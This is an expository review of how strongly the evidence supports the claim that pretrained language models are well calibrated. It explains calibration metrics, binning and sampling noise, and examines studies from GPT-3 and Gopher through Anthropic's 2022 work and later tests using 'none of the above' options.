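# How strong the evidence is that pretrained language models are well calibrated

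## What the claim says and how calibration is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network on an enormous body of text so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or something else. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions with good replies, on human preferences between replies, or on other rewards. The result is a post-trained model, called a chat model if it is meant for conversation. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on public and licensed data,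 then trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer.

A forecaster's probabilities can be trusted if they match how often the predicted events happen, and statisticians call such a forecaster calibrated. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. We can test a language model the same way, by collecting the answers to which it gave a 70% probability and checking whether about 70% of them are right.

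The common view is that base models are well calibrated and that post-training makes their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) treats this as settled, describing base models as generally well calibrated and instruction-tuned ones as significantly miscalibrated. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already cited the good calibration of base models as a finding of earlier work. The best-known illustration of the common view is a pair of diagrams that OpenAI published for GPT-4.

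### Three claims in one sentence

"Base models are well calibrated" leaves out what they are calibrated at. People who repeat the sentence may mean any of these:

- The text claim: on ordinary text, next-token probabilities match frequencies. Take all the places where a base model gives its favourite next token 0.6; in about 60% of them, that token is what the author wrote.
- The exam claim: on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities of the letters match how often the options are correct.
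- The general claim: whatever the question and whatever form the answer takes, the model's confidence in its own answers matches how often they are right.

The text claim could be true of a model even if the exam claim is false, and both could be true even if the general claim is false. This is easy to miss because each claim in the list sounds like a special case or a slight extension of the one next to it.

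A model can be well calibrated on ordinary text and badly calibrated on exam answers, because calibration is an average over a collection of predictions and exam answers make up a tiny part of ordinary text. If one token in every 100,000 is the letter of an exam answer, and a model's probabilities are off by 0.5 at every such token, its average error over the whole text rises by at most 0.000005, which is too small for any measurement on text to detect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap in its theoretical argument that pretraining tends to produce calibration (discussed later, with free-form answers). It concedes in a footnote that the argument needs a separate assumption for each test set.

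What counts as right also differs. A prediction about text is right if it matches what somebody wrote, while an exam answer is right if it matches the facts. If most writers repeat a popular myth, a perfectly calibrated predictor of text gives the myth a high probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) lists among its limitations that it does not separate the truth from what humans say.

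Tests of the two claims have also given different results. Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They picked random positions in held-out text and checked whether each model's predicted token matched the original. The calibration error (defined below) stayed under 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest model and the largest. Then they gave the same models MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and the error fell steadily as the models grew. So a Pythia model's low error on text was not enough to predict its error on the exam.

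It is harder to generalize from multiple-choice exams to other tasks. A lettered question shows the model all the candidate answers and asks for a single token, and both features help. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell, calibration got much worse, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. If the model has to write its answer freely, it is no longer obvious how to measure its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one of those strings understates the probability of the answer. They see no reason in advance to expect ordinary pretraining to produce calibration at the level of meaning, though they go on to find a good deal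 of it.

### Ways to read off a confidence

Before anyone can score a model's confidence, they need a number for it, and there are three usual ways to get one.

The first is the option-letter probability. The researcher writes a prompt that contains a question with options A to D and ends with "Answer:", then reads the probability of each letter as the next token, so the model does not have to write anything. The network's raw output is a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, giving token $k$ the probability $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

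To measure P(True), the researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether that answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True" (or of the letter that stands for it). This works for answers of any length, including ones the model has just written. In a four-option multiple-choice question, the option letters share a total probability of 1, but P(True) is measured separately for each option, so a model can put 0.9 on "True" for all four.

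With verbalised confidence, the model writes out its confidence, either as a percentage or as a phrase picked from a list. If it picks a phrase, the researcher has to decide what number the phrase stands for. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues space seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1, which puts "somewhat high" at 0.67. Some of the error they report with this method could therefore come from the spacing.

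A calibration result applies only to a particular model, set of questions and way of reading confidence. The way of reading confidence can change the result a lot, even for the same base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters about every option of their MMLU questions in turn. The calibration error was an excellent 0.02 when they used P(True), but a very poor 0.46 when the model wrote its confidence as a percentage. P(True) doesn't always do well, though. Kadavath and colleagues found it poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no solved examples, with values that bunched around 50%.

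### Definitions and formulas

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work copies. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence in that answer and $Y$ for the correct answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

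No finite test can check this directly, because confidence varies continuously. A value such as 0.7312 may appear only once in a benchmark, and a single right or wrong answer can't show how often the model is right at that confidence. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$, they compute the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of correct answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate that the model is calibrated, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both warn that a plain diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point based on five answers looks as reliable as one based on five thousand.

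The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of the bins. With $N$ predictions in $M$ bins,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. The formula uses the absolute difference, so the same ECE can result from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mix of the two.

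The Brier score needs no bins. If $f_i$ is the probability given to prediction $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not,

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2.$$

The Brier score measures more than the ECE does. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) note in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that this squared error is the sum of the squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term, which reflects how well the probabilities separate what happens from what does not. A model can therefore have a poor Brier score and a low ECE.

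Temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibration in this literature, divides all the logits by one constant $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. The ranking of the options does not change, so accuracy stays the same.

### One model, two scores

A model gives four probabilities on a four-option question, and studies score them in two ways. Top-answer scoring uses only the option with the highest probability. All-option scoring treats each option as a separate prediction, including the three wrong answers. The two methods give different calibration figures for the same behaviour.

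Suppose a model answering four-option questions always gives its top answer a probability of 0.80 and is right 70% of the time. It splits the remaining 0.20 evenly among the other three options, and when its top answer is wrong, each of those three is equally likely to be correct.

| | Probability given | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top option | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Each of the other three | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.033 |

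Top-answer scoring uses only the upper row and gives an ECE of 0.10. All-option scoring gives the upper row a quarter of the weight and the lower row three quarters, so the ECE is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.033 = 0.05, half the top-answer figure for the same model. In this simple setup, with $K$ options, all-option scoring multiplies the gap by $2/K$, so on ten-option questions the ECE would be 0.02.

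Neither convention is wrong. Top-answer scoring fits a user who sees one answer and wants to know how far to trust it. Kumar and colleagues make the case for looking at the rest with a medical example: if a system gives 50% to a benign tumour and 10% to an aggressive cancer, the patient cares a great deal whether the 10% is accurate. (Their version computes the error for each class separately. Pooling all the options, as the language-model studies do, is more forgiving, because a model that favours the letter A and neglects D can have the two faults cancel inside a bin.)

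Comparing numbers across the conventions causes problems, and so does overlooking which one a paper uses. In their 2022 study, Kadavath and colleagues draw their reliability diagrams from all the options but compute the ECE from top answers only, which they mention in an appendix makes the ECE larger. The diagrams and the ECE therefore show two different quantities.

In the 2026 study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they score all four options, but their option-letter figures are probably top-answer scores. They report that the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 is right on 58% of questions and has an ECE of 0.42. A model with that accuracy that always put all its probability on one letter would get 0.42 under top-answer scoring and 0.21 under all-option scoring. Other post-trained models in the table show the same pattern. The P(True) and percentage figures fit all-option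 scoring, so the comparison of those two methods above is safe, but comparing either with option letters is risky.

### Why a perfect model never scores zero

Toss a fair coin a hundred times and it will seldom land heads exactly fifty times. The same happens inside every bin. Suppose a bin holds $n$ predictions, each with a true chance $p$ of being right, and suppose the model gives exactly $p$ to all of them. The share that turn out right has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations, or about 0.8 of one. So chance alone produces an expected gap of about

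$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $n = 100$, this is 0.037. The ECE takes absolute values, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and their total is positive however well calibrated the model is.

The problem is small on the whole of MMLU, where ten equally full bins hold about 1,400 questions each and the expected gap at $p = 0.7$ is 0.01. A single MMLU subject has around 250 questions, which raises the expected gap to above 0.07. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) checked the effect by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with realistic confidences, drew 200 predictions from it, and computed the ECE with 15 bins. They repeated this a million times, and the ECE was usually well above zero. In another simulation, they tested how large a test set must be to distinguish a miscalibrated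 model from a perfectly calibrated one. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

In the option-letter results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, fifteen of the eighteen accuracies, including those of all six base models, match whole multiples of 1/285 to the last printed digit. This suggests that they used a small part of MMLU, since five questions for each of its 57 subjects makes 285. On 285 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to have a measured calibration error of around 0.05. Their six base models have errors between 0.04 and 0.10. The lowest of these are about as low as a test of that size can show, and they would look much the same if the true error were 0 or 0.03.

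Noise also biases measured calibration error upward. Roelofs and colleagues found that this bias is worst for models close to perfect calibration, since a large real gap outweighs the random one. When someone compares a well-calibrated base model with a badly calibrated chat model on a small test, the noise raises the base model's measured error more. The comparison then understates the difference between them, so if anything the bias makes the evidence for the popular claim look weaker than it is.

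### Bins, and how to do without them

Using fewer, fuller bins reduces noise but hides real errors. If a model is overconfident on half the predictions in a bin and underconfident on the other half, the errors can cancel out in the bin's average. Kumar and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the binned error is never higher than the true error, and they construct a case in which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49. For an image classifier that they had recalibrated, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

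The placement of bin edges also matters. Equal-width bins divide the scale into fixed ranges, 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, but predictions do not spread evenly across them. If the four letters share all the probability, the top one can never fall below 0.25, so two of ten bins stay empty under top-answer scoring. A confident model also puts most of its answers in the last bin, and the remaining bins with few predictions are noisy. Equal-count bins set the edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count bins gave the less biased estimate every time. Zhu and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten equal-width bins, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten equal-count bins.

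Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it, which Kumar and colleagues do for the ECE by simulation. They treat the observed share of correct answers in each bin as if it were the truth, draw many simulated shares from a bell curve around it with the spread expected for a bin of that size, and recompute the ECE each time. The simulated scores are higher on average than the measured one, and they subtract this excess as an estimate of how much chance inflated the measured score. For the squared version of the error, they have an exact correction term and prove that the number of predictions needed for a decent estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins itself as in the uncorrected method.

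Roelofs and colleagues propose a different fix, which keeps adding bins, each with the same number of predictions, as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This method did best on simulated models with realistic errors. The subtraction method did better on models that are calibrated, so it is the more natural choice for base models if the popular claim that they are well calibrated is right.

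Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, drop the bins because even the exact ECE can jump when predictions barely change. A model that gives 0.5 to everything and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. If its probability rises to 0.501 wherever it is going to be right and falls to 0.499 wherever it is going to be wrong, accuracy becomes 1 at the higher value and 0 at the lower, and the ECE jumps to about 0.5. SmoothECE avoids this by averaging the difference between outcome and prediction over nearby predictions, with less weight on those farther away. The width of the averaging window must equal the resulting error, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, so the researcher has nothing to tune. The method does not subtract the noise, but its diagrams show the density of predictions along the curve and an uncertainty band from resampling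 the data, which ordinary reliability diagrams leave out. Nakkiran and colleagues use SmoothECE in their work on free-form answers.

### Calibration without knowledge

A model that gives 0.25 to each of four options on every question is perfectly calibrated. A quarter of its picks are right, so its ECE is zero apart from noise, but it is useless because it never favors one option over another. The problem is easier to miss in less extreme cases. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives 0.70 to every answer it picks also has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% that are wrong.

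The Brier score ranks the more accurate model higher if it counts all four answer options. The model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.1875, while the one that gives 0.70 to its top answer and 0.10 to each of the others gets 0.12, where lower is better. The order reverses when only the top answer is scored. The even spread still gets 0.1875, but the model that is right 70% of the time gets 0.21. Squared error on a yes-or-no event is easiest to keep low when the event is very likely or very unlikely, and a 25% chance of being right is closer to an extreme than a 70% chance. Accuracy therefore still has to be checked alongside the Brier score, at least when only top answers count.

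The Pythia results are an example of this. At every size, the models' accuracy on MMLU was only slightly better than random choice, yet as the models grew, their calibration error fell and their confidences moved into a lower and narrower range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of what they can and cannot do. That may be true, but a model that spread its probability more evenly over four answer letters it could not tell apart would produce the same curve.

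## GPT-3, T5, Gopher and BIG-bench: measurements from 2020 to 2022

The first measurements of calibration in large language models conflicted. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and described OpenAI's GPT-3 as uncalibrated on it. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher, described Gopher as well calibrated on MMLU. Both were base models, and both groups measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters.

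### Confidence by subject

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the exam to the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and took the most probable of the four letters as its answer. The prompt contained either the question alone (zero-shot) or up to five solved questions from the same subject before it (few-shot). GPT-3 got about 38% right zero-shot and 44% few-shot, compared with 25% for guessing.

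Hendrycks and colleagues averaged GPT-3's confidence within each of the exam's 57 subjects and compared it with the model's accuracy in that subject. They did not report an ECE for the whole exam. Zero-shot, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 24 percentage points, and the correlation between the two across subjects was 0.63. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest gap shrank to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81, but they still called the model miscalibrated.

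The 24-point gap is the largest among 57 subjects, so it is not equivalent to an ECE of 0.24. Some of the gap is also due to chance. The smallest subjects have only 100 questions, so at an accuracy near 40%, their scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Across 57 subjects, even a perfectly calibrated model would probably have a largest gap of around 10 points. GPT-3's largest zero-shot gap is far above that, but its largest few-shot gap is only slightly above it.

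Averaging by subject can hide errors that the ECE would detect, because errors within a subject can cancel even if they fall in different ECE bins. It can also reveal errors that don't show up in the ECE. Suppose a model's confidence is 50% on every history and algebra question, and it gets 60% of the history and 40% of the algebra right. Each subject then has a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy, but if both have the same number of questions, the ECE over all of them is zero.

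Hendrycks and colleagues give a binned figure for one subject, a zero-shot root-mean-square calibration error of 19.4% on Elementary Mathematics. This measure squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root, so it gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. They picked the subject as an example of bad calibration, and it was one of GPT-3's weakest, so the figure doesn't represent the exam as a whole. Some of the model's confident mistakes were near misses. On a question about the number of chromosomes in human body cells, few-shot GPT-3 gave a probability of 97.5% to 23, the number of pairs.

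Gopher has 280 billion parameters and answered 60% of MMLU questions correctly when given five solved examples. The evidence for its calibration is a single scatter plot with one point per subject, much like the chart for GPT-3, and *Scaling Language Models* reports no calibration error. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models and how much from the standards of the people judging them. Gopher may well have been better calibrated, but another group might have called few-shot GPT-3, with its correlation of 0.81, reasonably calibrated too.

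Solved examples clearly helped GPT-3 on MMLU, though adding more of them does not always improve calibration. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reports that on question answering, GPT-3 was 5.8 points less accurate with 2 examples than with 64, but better calibrated. The two findings fit together if the first few examples do most of the work by showing the model what kind of answer to give. Most of the remaining error was overconfidence. Even so, the confidences ranked answers well: on the benchmark Natural Questions, the tenth of answers with the highest confidence were right 83% of the time. (By late 2022, OpenAI offered both base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, so results for "GPT-3" from that time are not automatically results for a base model.)

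### Scoring the words of an answer

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether T5, BART and GPT-2 are well calibrated when they answer questions, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". That answer covers both models that had only been pretrained and models that had also been fine-tuned on question-answering datasets. The paper focuses on UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned T5, and Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BART and GPT-2 by the same recipe.

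Among the models with no training beyond pretraining, only GPT-2 is a base model in the strict sense, because it learned to predict the next token. T5 learned to fill in gaps in web text, and BART learned to restore damaged text.

The models saw each question with its lettered candidate answers, but Jiang and colleagues did not read the probabilities of the letters. They computed the probability of each answer's full wording. For a question $X$ and an answer $Y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, this is

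$$P(Y \mid X)=\prod_i P(y_i \mid X, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

They then divided each answer's probability by the total for all the candidates, so that the confidences summed to 1, and computed the ECE with all-option scoring.

This method easily produces extreme confidences because small differences between tokens multiply. Suppose two candidates have four tokens each, and every token of one is twice as probable as the matching token of the other. The first candidate is then 16 times as probable, so it gets a confidence of 94% if these are the only two candidates. Confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94.

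The table gives averages over several multiple-choice benchmarks, not including MMLU. Accuracy is before any correction.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Lowest ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large (0.7 billion parameters) | Pretraining only | 27% | 0.244 | not reported |
| BART (0.4 billion) | Pretraining only | 30% | 0.225 | not reported |
| T5 (3 billion) | Pretraining only | 31% | 0.231 | not reported |
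| T5 (11 billion) | Pretraining only | 36% | 0.206 | not reported |
| GPT-2 large | Fine-tuned on questions | 41% | 0.243 | 0.067 |
| BART | Fine-tuned on questions | 66% | 0.166 | 0.064 |
| UnifiedQA (3 billion) | Fine-tuned on questions | 77% | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| UnifiedQA (11 billion) | Fine-tuned on questions | 82% | 0.067 | 0.031 |

On MMLU, T5 with 3 billion parameters got 27% right and had an ECE of 0.248. In the simple setup described earlier, all-option scoring halves the error on four-option questions, so this corresponds to a top-answer ECE of roughly 0.5. The model's accuracy was close to chance, but its probabilities were extreme instead of evenly spread.

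These are poor results for pretrained models, but the test was hard because the models were given no solved examples and their confidence depended on the exact wording of each answer. The results are evidence against the general claim, but much weaker evidence against the exam claim, which concerns the probabilities of answer letters.

Fine-tuning cut the calibration error of the smaller T5 by more than half and left GPT-2's almost unchanged. But the models were fine-tuned on questions with correct answers, which is quite different from training a chat model on human preferences, so the result provides little evidence on whether preference training harms calibration, as the second half of the popular view holds.

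Jiang and colleagues applied their corrections only to the fine-tuned models. They first trained the models further with an objective that compares the candidate answers with one another, which lowered the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA's error on MMLU from 0.222 to 0.144. Temperature scaling then lowered it to 0.075. Much of the error therefore came from probabilities that were too extreme, which one constant can largely fix. On the other benchmarks, however, the corrected model became underconfident in its high-probability answers, because the temperature learned from the training datasets (1.35) was higher than the best value for the test datasets (1.13).

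Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, gave a broader view of how much the task matters. Their benchmark, HELM, covers 30 models, usually with five solved examples in the prompt. They computed the ECE from the top answer with ten equal-count bins. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, they scored the text of each ending separately. The two most accurate models were both badly calibrated:

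- OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which is instruction-tuned, got 81.5% right and had an ECE of 0.286.
- Cohere's xlarge, a model with 52 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, got 81.1% right and had an ECE of 0.341.

So the base model did worse than the instruction-tuned one. (These are different models from different companies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.)

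Overconfidence alone can't explain errors this large, because a model that is right 81% of the time and gives every answer 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.19. Both models must have been badly underconfident on many questions. Underconfidence may also explain an odd pattern in HELM. On HellaSwag, more accurate models had higher calibration errors, with a correlation above 0.85, while on the science questions of OpenBookQA, more accurate models were better calibrated. If a scoring method keeps every model's confidence low, the most accurate models will have the largest calibration errors.

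On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the same Cohere model had an error of just 0.06. (HELM also mentions errors of about 0.5 for AI21's J1 models, but Liang and colleagues note elsewhere that the probabilities from AI21 were incorrect, so those figures are best ignored.)

The prompt format also determines whether a model's confidences reflect any knowledge of the task. OPT, Meta's 175-billion-parameter base model, got 79% of HellaSwag right when each ending had its own prompt, and 30% when the prompt listed the endings with letters. A calibration test in the lettered format would have measured a model that was mostly guessing, even though it could do the task well in the other format.

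### Classifiers built on pretrained models

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, reported much lower errors than any of these, but they measured the probabilities of fine-tuned classifiers. They started with two pretrained encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a whole text into vectors instead of writing a continuation. They then fine-tuned them on labelled examples for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting questions that mean the same thing, and choosing the best of four endings. Despite its title, the paper therefore doesn't directly support the claim about base models.

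The paper's phrase "out-of-the-box" adds to the confusion. Desai and Durrett use it for models they had already fine-tuned but whose outputs they had not yet corrected with temperature scaling or any other method.

On test data from the same source as the training data, the ECE was between 0.018 and 0.027, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. On data from other sources, it ranged from 0.036 to 0.126. A classifier can have a low ECE without a pretrained Transformer. On the sentence-inference task, one such classifier with 382,000 parameters had an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.025 for BERT and 0.019 for RoBERTa. Pretraining made a clearer difference on unfamiliar data. When Desai and Durrett took classifiers trained to choose endings and tested them on HellaSwag, the small one had an ECE of 0.404 and RoBERTa had 0.119.

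This is decent evidence that pretraining is a good starting point for a classifier, but it doesn't show whether a base model's next-token probabilities are calibrated when the model answers a question from a prompt. Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction between their own work and this paper.

### The picture in mid-2022

By then, model size looked like the most promising explanation for the conflicting results. The larger T5 had a slightly lower error than the smaller one, and Gopher, the largest model of all, had the most favourable verdict. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors, pointed the same way. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of those authors, summarises the finding: calibration improved with scale but remained poor in absolute terms. (The format may have mattered here too, since Kadavath and colleagues soon found good calibration on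 BIG-bench questions with lettered options.)

It was reasonable to conclude from these studies that larger base models tend to be better calibrated, that a few solved examples help, and that the best models' confidence roughly follows their accuracy from one exam subject to the next. There was too little evidence to call base models well calibrated in general, because the support came mainly from Gopher's scatter plot and the published errors for smaller pretrained models were large. None of the studies compared a large base model with a chat model made from it, so they could not establish whether chat training harms calibration.

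## Anthropic's 2022 study of models up to 52 billion parameters

Anthropic, a company that trains its own language models, published the fullest case for the popular claim that pretrained models are well calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues reported that their largest base model was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The abstract limits this finding to questions "in the right format", and much of the paper tests how changing the format affects calibration.

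Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether a model can judge its own answers, which they saw as a step towards honest AI systems. They started with questions that had lettered answer options, which were the easier case, and removed the help this format gives in later experiments.

### Models, questions and prompts

The study covers four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, which Anthropic had pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Kadavath and colleagues left out smaller models because those did poorly on many of the tests. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench and from four other benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception), QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) and LogiQA (logic puzzles).

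Each prompt labeled the answer options (A), (B) and so on, and the researchers took the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. DeepMind had used the same layout for Gopher, and Gopher's promising results on MMLU led the Anthropic group to try various formats.

The models answered both zero-shot and with five solved examples, which the researchers drew at random from the test set. Such examples are unusually helpful, though they don't give the answer away as long as a question never appears in its own prompt. In BIG-bench they came from the same task as the question, so the model could learn from them how hard the task is, or that "no" is usually the right answer. On MMLU they came from the whole exam, so a chemistry question might follow five questions on law and history. GPT-3's MMLU examples were more helpful because they came from the same subject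 as the question. The five-shot results therefore measure how well the models do when someone has solved questions from the same source, which an ordinary user seldom has.

### What the curves and the errors measure

The paper's reliability diagrams include the probabilities a model gives to all answer options, but its expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the top answers, to match other work. The same model can therefore have a curve close to the diagonal and a mediocre ECE on the same questions.

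The all-option diagrams also contain little information about confident answers. On a four-option question, only the top option can have a probability above 0.5. Top options make up a quarter of the plotted probabilities, so at most two and a half of the ten equally full bins can lie above 0.5. Answers with confidence anywhere from 60% to 99% therefore share two or three points at the upper end, and most of the other points show only that options given low probabilities are rarely correct. The diagrams are a reasonable test of the whole distribution, but they have only one or two points that help show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

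The study shows calibration errors only as points on graphs, without printed values. Trends are visible, such as larger models doing better and some formats doing worse than others, but the 52-billion-parameter model can't be compared precisely with models in other studies.

### Size, examples and letters

On BIG-bench, calibration error fell in almost all cases as the models grew, and adding five solved examples to the prompt reduced it further. Calibration was typically good even without examples. The largest model's probabilities were also close to its actual accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA, QuALITY and LogiQA.

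The TruthfulQA result is the most surprising on that list, because a model that predicts human text well should give popular myths a high probability. Larger models had a reputation for doing worse on TruthfulQA, but Kadavath and colleagues did not see this decline when the models were shown the answer options. The LogiQA result is less impressive than it looks, because the test was hard for these models, and a model that spreads its probability evenly across the options can be calibrated without any skill at logic.

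Accuracy and calibration error showed no noticeable correlation across the individual BIG-bench tasks, which suggests that the good calibration is not just a by-product of high accuracy.

Calibration was much better with lettered options than in BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues explain that an answer can be worded in many ways, which split its probability, as in the earlier example of "Paris" and "It's Paris". The label (B) has only one wording, and because it is a single token, the researcher doesn't have to multiply the probabilities of several tokens.

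They also call it crucial that the model sees the options before it chooses. This may well be right, and it fits the large errors in HELM, where each HellaSwag ending had its own prompt. But the comparison with BIG-bench's default format can't establish it, because that format shows the options too. The comparison isolates the effect of answering with a letter. It also raises a doubt about the explanation, because calibration got worse even though a model that can copy an option from a list is unlikely to paraphrase it. Something else, perhaps the multiplication of token probabilities, probably contributes.

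### "None of the above"

A multiple-choice question tests only how a model compares the options. The model can put 80% on option B because A, C and D look worse, without estimating whether B is right. To test whether models can also judge if an option is right, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of every question with "none of the above", which lowered both accuracy and calibration. On MMLU, calibration for option D alone was much worse with the replacement than without it. The 52-billion-parameter model was biased against the new option, and giving it five or twenty solved examples did not remove the bias.

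The replacement may have spoiled some of the questions. Kadavath's group thought it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU, but Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, sorted the exam with the help of GPT-4o and judged that only about 73% of science and technology questions and 50% of social science questions suit it. In one of their examples, the right name for an unborn animal at a certain stage is "a fetus". Take that away, and "an embryo" becomes a defensible answer. (Their labels are rough: on a sample of 200 questions, the model agreed with human judges 72% of the time.)

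The two assessments are closer than they seem. Replacing option D with "none of the above" does no harm when D was wrong, because the right answer is still on the list. If D is right for a quarter of the questions and the replacement doesn't work for roughly four in ten of those, it spoils only about a tenth of the exam. But "none of the above" is marked as the correct answer to every spoiled question, so these questions make a model look more biased against that option than it is.

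The bias is still real, because later studies found it after removing the doubtful questions or the ones a model could not answer. Tam and colleagues gave 28 models only questions that were suited to having an option replaced with "none of the above". Accuracy typically fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the right answer, and barely changed when it replaced a wrong one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, kept only the MMLU and medical questions that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options, so ignorance is unlikely to be the cause. On the MMLU questions, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters picked "none of the above" 31% of the time when that was the right answer, even after seeing examples with that answer. GPT-4o picked it 69% of the time. They suggest that the models look for the least incorrect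 option instead of a correct one.

More recent models still do this, though less often. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from ten-option mathematics questions, told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and warned them that wrong picks would be penalized. GPT-5 still chose an invalid option 12% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 21% of the time, although both had solved over 96% of the original questions. The problem may be larger outside mathematics, since GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 47% of the time on a smaller set of questions from many MMLU subjects.

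These follow-ups record which answers models choose rather than the probabilities they assign, and many of the models are post-trained, so the results don't measure how badly a base model's calibration suffers. The weakness may not be typical of base models. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models addition problems with two wrong options and no option for rejecting both, and checked whether they objected or supplied the right sum. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B did one or the other 99% of the time, and its post-trained version 16%. For DeepSeekMath-7B the figures were 92% for the base model, 12% after instruction tuning and 100% after further training on preferences. But the prompt told the models to reply only with A or B, so a base model could score well by being bad at following instructions.

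### True or false

Asking about one answer at a time avoids any problem caused by comparing options. Kadavath and colleagues turned each BIG-bench question into two, one proposing the correct answer and one proposing a randomly chosen wrong answer, and measured P(True), the probability the model gave that the proposed answer was true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident when it rated an answer almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The results on MMLU were similar.

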